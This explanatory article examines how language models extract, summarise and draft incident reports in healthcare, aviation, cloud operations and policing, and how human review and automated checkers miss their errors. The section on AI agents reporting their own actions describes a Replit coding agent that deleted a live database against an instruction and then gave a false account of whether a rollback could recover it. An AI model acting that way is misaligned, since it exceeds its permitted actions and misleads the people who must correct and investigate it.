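| Event | 90 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Cause | 84 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Contributing factors | 72 | 17 | 2 | 9 |

Reporters nearly always write down what happened, but often leave out why. One reporter wrote little more than that a patient had received oxycodone 10/5 mg instead of Oxynorm 10 mg, followed by the words "Monitoring of the patient". Gemma-2 listed two contributing factors, the lack of a double-check system and inadequate patient monitoring. The reporter had not mentioned double checks. The monitoring was probably what staff did after the mistake, but the model seems to have treated it as a cause.

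Errors like these don't cancel out in a large database, because a model that fills gaps with the usual explanations will inflate the factors that safety teams already expect to find. Denecke and Paula name the lack of double-checking as a recurring theme across the whole database. It may well be one, but the model added it to at least one report that doesn't mention it, so some of its frequency may come from the model. If the error rates in the sample held for all 10,063 reports, about 900 would have contributing factors that nobody had reported and another 1,700 would have wrong ones, though the researchers caution that their sample of 100 reports is not representative. Newer models would probably do better, including ones small enough to run on a laptop.

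Work in other fields has found a similar gap between identifying the gist of a cause and getting its details right. In *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of construction accident narratives, the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.1% on behavioural factors when matching keywords were enough, but 38.6% when its extract had to match the annotators' exactly. One extra word can fail an exact match, so the lower figure probably understates the model's ability, but an analyst still needs the right passage to verify a cause. *Is LLM a reliable risk detector?* tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 573 medical incident reports involving electronic record systems. The best model accurately extracted more than half of the risk factors but may still have missed many.

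A single distorted report matters more in the nuclear industry because reports are so few. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) draws on formal event reports from Chinese power plants, which contain a narrative, a root-cause analysis and corrective actions. It warns that such reports are scarce and incomplete, and that the usual large-sample assumptions don't apply. With only a few dozen events of one kind, two or three invented causes could look like a trend. *G-SHARE* (2026), also based on Chinese nuclear reports, warns that a model asked for a diagnosis in one step may reach logically inconsistent conclusions. It instead takes the model through the steps of a formal diagnostic guideline, which at least gives a reviewer intermediate answers to check.

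Another safeguard is to link every extracted statement to its source. Cosma, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Multi-Document Summarisation for Extracting Insights on Racial Inequalities*, did this for 188 British investigation reports on maternity incidents. Their software sorted 3,760 sentences under 27 concepts such as teamworking and risk assessment, grouped similar sentences, and had a model summarise each group. It stored each summary with the identifiers of all the sentences in its group, so a reader could look them up. However, some of those sentences were left out of the summary, and a reader can't tell which sentence supports which claim. The software also favoured sentences with negative connotations, so much of what staff did well was probably lost before the model summarised the text.

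Links to individual sentences would be especially useful for systems that turn accident narratives into graphs of causes, because an arrow between two events usually doesn't show when the narrative called the connection only possible. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) cites several such systems.

### Summaries of security and aviation incidents

Summarising a single incident should be easier than analysing thousands, since the model can be given the whole case file. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested such summaries on 50 closed security cases at Google from 2022 and 2023, including malware infections, phishing and break-ins to cloud systems. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old, summarised each case from the investigators' notes. Fifteen security analysts then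 compared the model's summaries with those analysts had written at the time, without labels, and said which was better and why.

They made 211 comparisons and preferred the human summary in 61% of them. They criticised the model's summary for missing critical details in 35% of comparisons and for inaccuracies in 42%. Each case came up about four times, so one bad summary could count repeatedly.

Many of the inaccuracies would mislead an investigator. One summary gave the impression that security software had blocked a piece of malware before it ran, although the first stage had run. Another credited a support engineer with advice that had come from the security analyst. A third described a project owner as working to improve security, although nobody had recorded this. A later reader would assume someone was already fixing the weakness.

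The prompt probably contributed to these faults. It called for two or three sentences without technical words or exact dates, so some omissions followed the instructions. It also included a question about what people had done or were doing to resolve the incident. As with the required fields in Usman's tests, a model may answer such a question even when the notes don't contain the answer.

The human summaries also left out relevant details. In 41% of comparisons, analysts credited the model's summary with relevant details, many of which were missing from the human one. But they found factual errors in the human summaries only nine times (4%), so by these counts inaccuracy was mainly a problem with the model's summaries.

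Kramer and colleagues then had analysts edit 75 of the model's drafts, and the analysts reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of them. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited ones in 77% of 150 comparisons. This is the study's best evidence for AI help, though the comparison was uneven, since the people who wrote the original summaries may have been working under pressure while the editors were taking part in an experiment. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, against 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant in this sample.

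In aviation, pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. In *Large Language Models for Aviation Safety*, Basil trained two small, older models, T5-Base and BART, to write synopses of these accounts, using 1,107 reports from 2018 to 2024. In one case, the flaps of an Airbus A321 failed to extend and the crew diverted to another airport. Both models called the aircraft a Boeing 737-800. Half of the reports in the dataset involved Boeing 737s, so the models may have defaulted to the most common type. Anyone using these synopses to count flap failures by aircraft type would attribute this one to Boeing instead of Airbus.

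Another report concerned a crew who lost their flight instruments during the climb. The captain explained that the navigation units had not been properly aligned and cited distractions and fatigue. Both models kept the loss of instruments but left out the captain's explanation, so a human error reads like an equipment fault. The omission may be partly due to a limit on input length. The average narrative was about 296 words long, but the models received only the first 256 tokens, or perhaps 200 words, so any reflection on causes near the end would have been cut off. Current models accept far longer texts.

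The automatic score was little help in finding these errors. For a report of falling oil quantity on a 737-700, BART named the wrong version of the aircraft but scored higher for similarity to the official synopsis (0.865) than T5-Base, which named the right one (0.842).

### Showing what is missing

Singapore General Hospital has tried a drafting tool that marks gaps instead of filling them. In its NARRATE project, a nursing supervisor who has investigated a fall or a medication error describes it aloud, and an AI scribe drafts the investigation report. The prompt follows the World Health Organization's model of the information an incident report needs, such as contributing factors and actions taken. The draft shows a placeholder for any key element the supervisor hasn't mentioned, and the supervisor must resolve it before filing the report.

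Teo, Huang and colleagues, in *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, compared 75 reports from mid-2025, before the AI scribe was in use, with 75 that supervisors wrote with it in early 2026. Two reviewers scored each report on nine items worth up to two points each, without being told whether the scribe had been used. The average score rose from 11.8 to 13.6 out of 18, although the reports did not get longer. Descriptions of the event were already nearly complete before the scribe. Explanations of its causes improved more, from 1.00 to 1.33 out of 2, but this gain was statistically significant in only one reviewer's scores.

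The new reports also had recognisable headings, which might have swayed the reviewers. The researchers therefore turned 60 reports into plain paragraphs and had the same reviewers score them again. The new reports' advantage in completeness remained, at 1.7 points, but their advantage in general writing quality was about half as large as in the main comparison.

Part of the improvement could be explained by better reporters being more likely to use the tool. Its use was voluntary and was recorded for about 40% of eligible reports, and no supervisor contributed to both groups. The checklist and the prompt also came from the same WHO model, so the study partly measured whether the tool produced what its designers had asked for.

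More seriously, nobody could measure the reports' accuracy, because the scribe keeps no audio and the reviewers had nothing to compare the reports with. A report with a plausible but false cause would have scored higher than one that left the cause out. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the reports are more factually correct, and they recommend that future studies keep the source material.

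The placeholder is still a good idea, because it makes an omission visible while there is time to ask the witness. But the hospital should also accept "not known". If supervisors must replace every placeholder with a fact, they will be under pressure to invent the details the model left out.

### What summarising does to a machine log

A machine log is a list of time-stamped lines that a device or program writes as it runs. It contains no hedged opinions for a model to distort, but a prose summary easily loses the order and number of the lines and the time between them, which are often what make the log useful as evidence.

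| Feature of the log | Why an investigator needs it | What a summary may do |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Two devices' clocks may differ by minutes | Merge both logs into one timeline without a warning |
| Order | Lines from the same second may have no known order | Join them with "then" or "after which" |
| Repeated lines | A warning that speeds up from one a minute to one a second suggests a worsening fault | Reduce them to "repeated warnings" |
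| Rare lines | One line among thousands may be the only trace of the trigger | Drop it as untypical |
| Silence | A sensor that stops reporting may have failed | Leave it out, since there is no line to summarise |

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, distinguishes extractive summaries, which consist of selected original lines, from abstractive ones, which are new narratives. An extractive summary can omit a crucial line, but it preserves the wording and timestamps of the lines it includes. Most of the systems reviewed organise the log, for instance by time or component, then select the evidence that seems important, and then write the summary. The selection step matters most to an investigator, because any line left out at that point will not appear in the summary.

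*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested 14 models on complete logs of computer failures. The three researchers work for Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. They collected 90 public incident reports written by engineers and used GPT-5.2 to create an artificial log and a reference summary from each report. The logs averaged about 56,000 entries, and the models could write and run code to search and count them. Each model had to describe the system, go through the incident phase by phase, and give a diagnosis with evidence and a level of confidence. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models tested, then graded the models' summaries from 0 to 1, with 0.75 meaning a "good match".

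GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.73, and at its medium setting took about seven minutes and cost $1.56 per log. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 0.49. Four of the eight open-weight models scored 0.12 or less, which matters to a plant that won't send its logs to an outside company. All of these models now have successors.

The best models scored close to the maximum for the diagnosis but only about 0.7 to 0.8 for the timeline and for supporting their claims with evidence. In the answers with the weakest evidence, the model had mostly omitted or misread the log entries that mattered. This may not matter to an engineer who needs to restore the service quickly, as long as the diagnosis is right, but it should matter to an investigator, who can't tell a correct diagnosis from an incorrect one without good evidence.

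Real logs are probably harder to summarize. The artificial logs have fewer kinds of message and leave out much of the unrelated activity of a full system, so a rare line is easier to spot. The log and the reference summary also come from the same model of the incident, and the graders never see the log, so they would not notice if the reference were wrong.

Models can also produce a convincing cause without any log. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from five cloud services, removed the causes, and asked eight models to guess them from the title and a summary, rather than summarise a stated cause. They scored the answers by similarity in meaning to the engineers' explanations, and all eight models scored between 77 and 82 out of 100 on the Microsoft Azure reports. They point out that an answer can score well on such measures and still name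 the wrong cause. A safety team that judges a drafting tool this way could approve one that writes fluent, relevant but false explanations.

According to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), software can now generate a root-cause report directly, without first locating and classifying the fault. This saves work but removes two results that an engineer could have checked separately.

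### Writing as part of the investigation

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in software systems, makes a broader objection to such reports in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, a June 2026 post on the blog Surfing Complexity. He accepts that models can save a lot of tedious work in gathering the data for a report, but he objects to having them write it.

People often think they understand an incident until they try to explain it. Writing the explanation in their own words makes them check whether it fits the evidence. Hochstein argues that if a model writes the text, nobody has to do this. The result will sound plausible to readers who don't know the details, even if it describes nonexistent connections between systems or misses an interaction that mattered. The person who asked for the draft wanted to save effort, so they probably won't check it carefully. The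 model also won't interview the people involved.

He considers this more dangerous than using models to write code or diagnose an outage. Wrong code fails a test and a wrong diagnosis leaves the system down, but nothing similar exposes a wrong report, so it gets filed and people learn the wrong lesson from it.

One analyst in the study by Kramer and colleagues independently made a similar point, saying that writing the summary forced them to step back from the details and check that they had answered the original questions, followed every lead and arrived at an account that made sense from start to finish. Among the other analysts, seven preferred to start from an AI draft and five preferred to write alone.

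Hochstein's claim about testing is somewhat too strong. An investigator can check the times in a report against the device logs and its quotations against a recording, if someone has kept them. Software engineers can sometimes reproduce a failure. A report's causal explanation is much harder to test. If it is wrong, the incident may happen again, but perhaps years later and at another site, where nobody connects it with the earlier report.

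His argument also assumes that people who write reports by hand do the thinking he describes. Many apparently don't have the time. The conventional reports in Singapore averaged 1.00 out of 2 for explaining causes, which the scoring guide describes as "partial or insufficient". Hochstein seems to have in mind engineers who spend a long time on one write-up, and his argument is convincing for them. But a nurse who would otherwise type three lines at the end of a shift may well think more if a tool presents questions about contributing factors instead of a blank box.

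AI help might also reduce under-reporting. Reporting is usually voluntary in healthcare, and staff who can dictate an account in two minutes will presumably report more near misses. None of the studies described here measured this. A hospital that introduces such a tool should expect its incident count to rise even if its wards become no more dangerous.

The third argument for using models is that they can find patterns in reports that nobody has time to read. AI Sweden's *Large language models to analyze healthcare incidents* (2026) describes a national project in which several Swedish regions are pooling their work on this. Anders Krifors, a chief medical officer in one of the regions, calls healthcare's collected reports a "goldmine". The Swiss study gives the argument some support, since its analysis with Gemma-2 showed that inadequate infection control became more important after 2020,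 as one would expect during a pandemic.

How safe it is to use a language model on incident reports depends on what the team does with the output. If the model searches thousands of reports and gives a safety officer fifty to read, a false match wastes a few minutes of the officer's time. False matches do more harm when the model counts causes and nobody reads the reports, because the errors end up in the statistics. The search can still miss relevant reports, so it shouldn't be the only way of finding them. For a serious incident, it would be sensible to have the model assemble the timeline and list what is missing, and to leave the explanation to someone who has spoken to the people involved.

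### When an AI agent reports on its own actions

AI agents now run commands on live systems, so a model may write the report on an incident that it caused. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". It also wrote that rolling the system back could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked.

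Lemkin could test the statement about the rollback, which was false, but nobody can test the statement about panic in the same way. The essay *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess* argues that language models have no special insight into their own behaviour. When asked why it deleted a file, a model produces a likely continuation of the conversation, as it would for any other question. People who have just deleted a database often write that they panicked, so a model is likely to write this too. The essay extends the argument to the written "reasoning" that many models produce before they answer.

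This probably goes too far if applied to everything an agent reports. The essay itself concedes that a model's account of itself is sometimes right. An agent often still has the list of its commands in the text it is working from, and can describe them correctly. But its account is then a rewrite of that list, with the same risks as any other rewrite. A human witness can add things no log captured, such as a smell or a remark, but an agent generally has only its stored text, so its account can't be trusted to fill a gap in the log.

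A first-person apology can also misdirect an investigation by presenting the deletion as the agent's lapse. It is more useful to ask why a coding agent had permission to delete a live database and why a written instruction was the only safeguard. Replit's chief executive addressed the first question by announcing that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

Investigators of such an event need the commands the agent ran, the system's responses, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the model version. The organisation should store these where the agent cannot write to them, since an agent with enough access to delete a database may also be able to delete or overwrite the log. The organisation should also keep the agent's own account in the file, labelled as a model's output and separate from the evidence.

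## Why review and sign-off miss errors

Organisations that use language models to write records nearly always guard against errors by having a named person read, correct and sign the draft. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals and surgeries to make sure that users review and approve a scribe's output before anything further happens to it. California requires an officer's signature on a police report that AI helped to write. Sign-off settles whose record it is, but the record's accuracy depends on how many of the draft's errors the signer finds.

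### What the signer can see, remember and spare time for

To check a draft, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. The nurse who signed the pump report at 07:00 had her memory of the night and a dictation she could have played back. A doctor with an AI scribe may have a transcript, depending on the product. NHS England suggests that buyers ask whether users can review the transcript and how long the supplier keeps the audio. Without a transcript or audio, the doctor has to check the note from memory and may miss errors, because models are good at writing plausible notes.

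Even checking a note against the transcript catches only some errors. If the software transcribed "Cetraben" as "cetirizine", the note will match the transcript, and only the audio or the doctor's memory can show that both are wrong.

Reviewers also have limited time. If reading a note against its transcript takes three minutes, 20 notes take an hour, which could use up much of the time the scribe was meant to save. Corrections add to this, and a poor draft can take up more of a doctor's time than it saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted replies to patients that drew on 146,000 online conversations at a large rural health system.

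Reviewers also read faster once they trust a tool. In their census of scribe errors, Fox and colleagues mention a workshop held by Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, where delegates said clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. The delegates called this reliance bias. A doctor who misses an error usually never finds out, so trust can grow even if the drafts get no better.

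Reading a draft may also change the memory that the reviewer is checking it against. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of the students asked about "smashed" remembered seeing broken glass, compared with 14% of those asked about "hit", though the film showed none. A draft note contains far more than one suggestive word. But a doctor knows that the draft may be wrong, while the students had no reason to distrust the question, so the effect on the doctor could be weaker. A witness to a serious incident can guard against the effect by writing down the main facts before opening the draft.

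### Recall and recognition

According to *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find because a doctor without the source must first recall what the patient said and then realise that the note lacks it. The paper adds that recall becomes harder when a doctor reviews the notes after seeing several more patients. By contrast, a doctor who reads "continue Prozac" and never mentioned Prozac only has to recognise the error.

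The argument is plausible, and it matters because omissions were the most common error in that test. But the researchers proposed it without measuring how many errors a busy doctor would catch.

### Doctors reviewing flawed drafts

Biro and colleagues did measure this in another 2025 study, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, using replies to patients instead of clinical notes. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

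In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI-generated drafts that each contained a problem. For each draft, at least 13 doctors missed the problem. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the problems, and only one doctor addressed all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

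epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits. Since 65% to 75% of doctors failed to correct each one, a good many must have edited the reply and still left the problem in. A hospital that treats edits in its audit trail as proof of careful review would therefore be misled, because a doctor may have improved the tone of a sentence without checking its facts.

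The results do not fit the argument about recall very well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to their census, reports that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. However, a doctor answering a message has the patient's words on the screen, while a doctor signing a scribe's note has to remember a conversation. Four flawed drafts are also too few to show a moderate difference between the two kinds of error. Clinicians probably still miss more omissions than fabrications in notes of conversations, but this has not been proven.

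The experiment was also limited to a simulation with 20 doctors from one hospital system. Doctors may read more carefully when a real patient will receive the reply, but they may read less carefully in ordinary work, where perhaps fewer than four drafts in 18 have a serious fault.

Access to the source helps reviewers, but they still appear to miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who read notes alongside the source found 50.4% of the omissions, and they consider that figure an optimistic upper bound. In another study, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself. They found 61.8% on average, but individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%, so detection depends heavily on the reviewer.

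There is less evidence about incident investigators. In the Google study by Kramer and colleagues, analysts reported corrections that show they were reading critically, but these corrections don't give a detection rate because they exclude the errors the analysts missed.

### How many errors remain after review

A simple model connects the quality of the drafts to the quality of the signed records:

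errors left = errors in drafts × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day. The census by Fox and colleagues found about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes, or 0.47 per note, under a very strict standard. Biro and colleagues' test of two scribes found 2.9 errors per note. The table uses two detection rates, the one third from the message experiment and a deliberately generous nine in ten.

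| Errors per draft | Errors in 20 drafts | Left if the doctor catches a third | Left if the doctor catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (strict count) | 9.4 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| 2.9 (residents' count) | 58 | 39 | 5.8 |

On the strict count, a doctor who catches a third of the errors signs off on about six a day, or nearly 1,400 in a year of 220 working days. A doctor who catches nine in ten still signs off on about 200 a year. Most of these errors may never hurt anyone, but any of them could matter if the note it is in later becomes evidence.

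These are illustrations rather than forecasts. They assume that reviewers catch errors in clinical notes at the same rate as in message replies, and that all errors are equally easy to find. But reviewers probably catch the glaring errors first, so the remaining errors will tend to be the most believable.

In this model, better drafts also do not automatically produce better records. If a vendor halves the number of errors, but doctors relax and their detection rate falls from two thirds to one third, the number of errors in signed notes stays the same. Nobody has shown that detection falls this steeply, but a hospital that measures only draft quality would not notice if it did.

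A doctor with little time can at least concentrate on the riskiest parts of a note. Fox and colleagues advise signers to read closely wherever serious errors clustered in their census, such as medication and physical examinations, and to check that the note doesn't record a proposed test or prescription as done.

Signers may still pass over the most fluent errors. An invented calendar date, for instance, looks like a sign of care.

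### What automated checkers can find

A second language model can compare each note with its transcript, and boredom does not affect its checking. For statements that a note does contain, such checkers are now close to clinicians' judgement. Fox and colleagues cite a test on hospital-stay summaries in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

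Their companion paper tested whether checkers also notice what is missing. The researchers needed notes with a known gap, so they listed the facts in each transcript and repaired a reference note until it covered them. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, altered or added, which gave 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. Nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note, which made them harder to remove, and 44% of the attempts to remove every mention of a fact failed the researchers' checks.

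A checker's score was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of an ordinary checker, all using GPT-5.4, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In real use the task is harder, because the checker sees one note and has no complete copy to compare it with. Under that condition, none of the eight flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes. Two designs tested on a Gemini model also did worse on omissions than on added or altered content, although one of them flagged single notes with omissions better than chance.

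One checker that the researchers' own company uses commercially did poorly on omissions partly because its instructions include the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Replacing that line with an instruction to report important omissions raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 16% to 26%. It flagged 12% of complete notes with either set of instructions. A hospital buying a checker should ask whether it looks for omissions.

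Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to examine. Detection of omissions improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which turns the search into a series of yes-or-no questions. They tried this both as separate steps and as a single long prompt. The table compares the two versions with the best of the eight ordinary checkers.

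| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | What the reviewer gets | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checker | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score | $0.036 |
| Lists facts, then checks each in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its severity and a transcript quote | $0.45 |
| Lists and checks facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score | $0.046 |

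The two new methods did better on omissions graded as critical, finding 39.7% and 58.9% of them. They nearly always failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. If a scribe leaves an allergy out of the allergy list but mentions it in the patient's history, either method will probably pass the note, and so might a doctor who has read all of it. A colleague who later checks only the list will not see the allergy.

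The rates also changed on notes from the commercial scribes. The checker with separate steps flagged 51.7% of notes that had a verified omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which the census had found nothing wrong. If about 15% of notes have an omission, as in the census, a doctor with 20 notes a day would get fewer than two correct flags and about four false ones. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the strict census rejected. Still, a hospital would have to adjust such a checker using its own notes before relying on it.

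Some software links each sentence of a draft note to the transcript passage it came from. This should make fabrications quicker to find, because the reviewer can open the passage and compare, and a sentence with no linked passage stands out. An omission has no sentence to link, so to help with omissions the software would have to mark the parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use. The transcript quotes in the step-by-step checker's flags do something similar. None of these methods work once someone deletes the transcript.

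### Errors that patients noticed

Patients sometimes notice errors that a health professional missed, and Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes several cases. Healthwatch, the statutory patient watchdog, began looking into AI scribes after patients told local branches that the tools were causing errors in their records. One patient recognised a misdiagnosis in a summary because they worked in healthcare. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, found that their notes in the NHS app didn't match what they had meant to say.

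The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which draws on the Guardian's reporting of the watchdog's warning, gives four more cases:

- A test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped "null", so the patient was left believing they had nerve damage of the kind seen in multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
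- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note recorded the doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

The Next Web describes such errors as slightly wrong versions of real sentences, rather than invented facts. That description fits "null demyelination", but the Prozac instruction was fabricated.

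Patients have some advantages as reviewers. They were in the room, they have one note to read instead of 20, and an error could harm them personally. But most can't tell whether a dose or a test result is right, and some never read their notes. Many also don't know that an AI scribe may have written them. In a YouGov poll for Healthwatch, nearly 90% of people who had an appointment in the past year said they weren't aware of AI scribing, though many of their clinicians may not have used it.

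The cases do not show how common such errors are. Healthwatch collected 44 stories from people who chose to take part, and one participant said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI scribes make summaries more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

Official reports are far rarer than the calculation above suggests. The MHRA runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients can report problems with medicines and medical devices. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for the health service, found that the scheme received only five reports about AI scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May. On the strict count, a single doctor who catches a third of the errors would sign off more than five errors in one day. The five reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent.

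Few of those errors would justify a report to a national regulator. Staff may have reported others through local incident systems instead, and clinicians can't report errors they haven't noticed. The scheme was also hard to use. When HSJ searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 suppliers registered with NHS England, it found only three. The MHRA has since added the rest. Hugh Harvey, who founded a health technology consultancy, also blamed low awareness and the effort of filing a report.

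### Who answers for a signed note

NHS England tells organisations to remind practitioners that they remain responsible for reviewing and revising an AI scribe's output. But the person who signs the record may not be the only one legally liable for a mistake. NHS England describes liability as complex and "largely uncharted", with little case law. An NHS trust or surgery can owe patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so it may have to pay a claim even where the software was at fault, and could then try to recover the money from the supplier. NHS England therefore recommends contracts that set out each party's liability, including for any templates that the hospital changes.

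A court judging an individual clinician would probably ask whether a reasonably careful colleague would have caught the error. A doctor could cite the message experiment to argue that missing such an error is normal, because most of the doctors tested did. A patient could reply that a careful doctor who knew how often such errors are missed would have checked the source. A clinician who used an unapproved product would presumably be in a weaker position, since NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check first that their organisation has approved the tool.

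Suppliers' duties depend largely on whether their product is a medical device. In July 2026, the MHRA clarified this for Great Britain in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. The classification depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, not on the technology. A product intended only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes "for a clinician to review" is not a medical device, according to the guidance as quoted in HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026). A product intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions is a device, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes in *AVT* (2026) that a disclaimer will not exempt a manufacturer from the rules if it makes medical claims through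 its marketing or design.

The exemption matters because makers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Suppliers of pure documentation tools have no such duty under the device rules. They must still meet the NHS's clinical safety standard for digital products, and those on NHS England's registry must describe how they monitor performance. But suppliers certify themselves for the registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

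Mills & Reeve considers the MHRA guidance a clarification of existing law, not a change of approach. But the requirements for suppliers seem to have eased. In October 2025, a notice about the planned registry listed by the AI and Digital Regulations Service required suppliers to hold class 1 medical device status. The current guidance calls for registration with the MHRA only where applicable.

Critics object that the exemption relies too heavily on the person who signs. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) is concerned about the burden on individual clinicians and trusts, and warns that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports objections from doctors and patient advocates that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The message experiment supports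 the critics, because the exemption relies on a clinician's review as a safeguard and the doctors in the experiment missed most of the errors.

Device status alone would not solve this. Manufacturers of Class 1 devices, the lowest-risk category, largely assess their own products. Whatever the category, someone would still have to measure how many errors remain in signed notes. In its guidance, NHS England assigns part of this work to the organisations that use scribes, which should ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, audit their own clinical documentation, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. But the guidance sets no acceptable error rate and no method for reviewing a draft. Healthwatch wants regulators to agree on consistent standards, including how clinicians should check summaries. A hospital could start by planting known errors in a sample of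 test drafts and counting how many its staff catch.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, announced an inquiry into scribes in adult acute hospitals on 6 August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* lists three subjects: how the technology has harmed or might harm patients, what risks it carries, and how people understand accountability for its safety. HSSIB found that hospitals are adopting scribes faster than their safety is being established, and that the systems for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents may not yet be mature enough to reveal new risks. It expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

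## Police reports and the missing first draft

When an error survives sign-off, the first draft can show whether the model made the error and the signer missed it, or the signer introduced it. Police reports are a well-documented case where this evidence is lost, because Axon designed its drafting tool, Draft One, to discard the drafts.

### From body-camera audio to a report

Axon sells Tasers, body-worn cameras and software in which police departments store their footage. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how Draft One produces a report. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can choose one or more recordings, enter the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and pick a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details to add, which the officer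 types or dictates. A language model then turns the transcript and these additions into a narrative, by default in the first person.

The model works only from words. It is a variant of ChatGPT and does not process the video, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants police to stop using such tools. If a suspect silently raises his hands, the draft will leave this out unless someone mentions it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see aloud and to repeat what people tell them. This fills gaps, but it can also add the officer's interpretations to the transcript. If an officer on a dark street says "he's reaching for something", the draft may state it as fact.

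Background noise can also end up in a draft report. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a draft from Heber City, Utah, that had an officer turning into a frog because a film was playing nearby. Anyone would catch that error, but one caused by a crime drama might have been harder to spot.

Axon has built several checks on the officer's review into the software. The draft contains placeholders where the audio lacked information, and the officer has to deal with each one before submitting the report. A department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which the officer must remove. It can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report, it matches their recollection and they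 are willing to testify to it.

These checks show that an officer looked at the text, but not that the officer compared it with the recording. An officer can spot a planted error such as the squirrel without listening to the audio. Moving words around counts towards the required changes, and many doctors in the patient-message experiment edited a flawed reply without removing the flaw. Officers in a newly created user role can open the transcript but cannot play the recording until an administrator allows it, so they would have to rely on memory to catch what the software misheard. An officer can also copy up to half of the draft, in short pieces, before having to sign anything.

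### A draft that vanished by design

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on police emails, policies, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Officers pasted the text into their department's records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but nothing showed which words came from the model.

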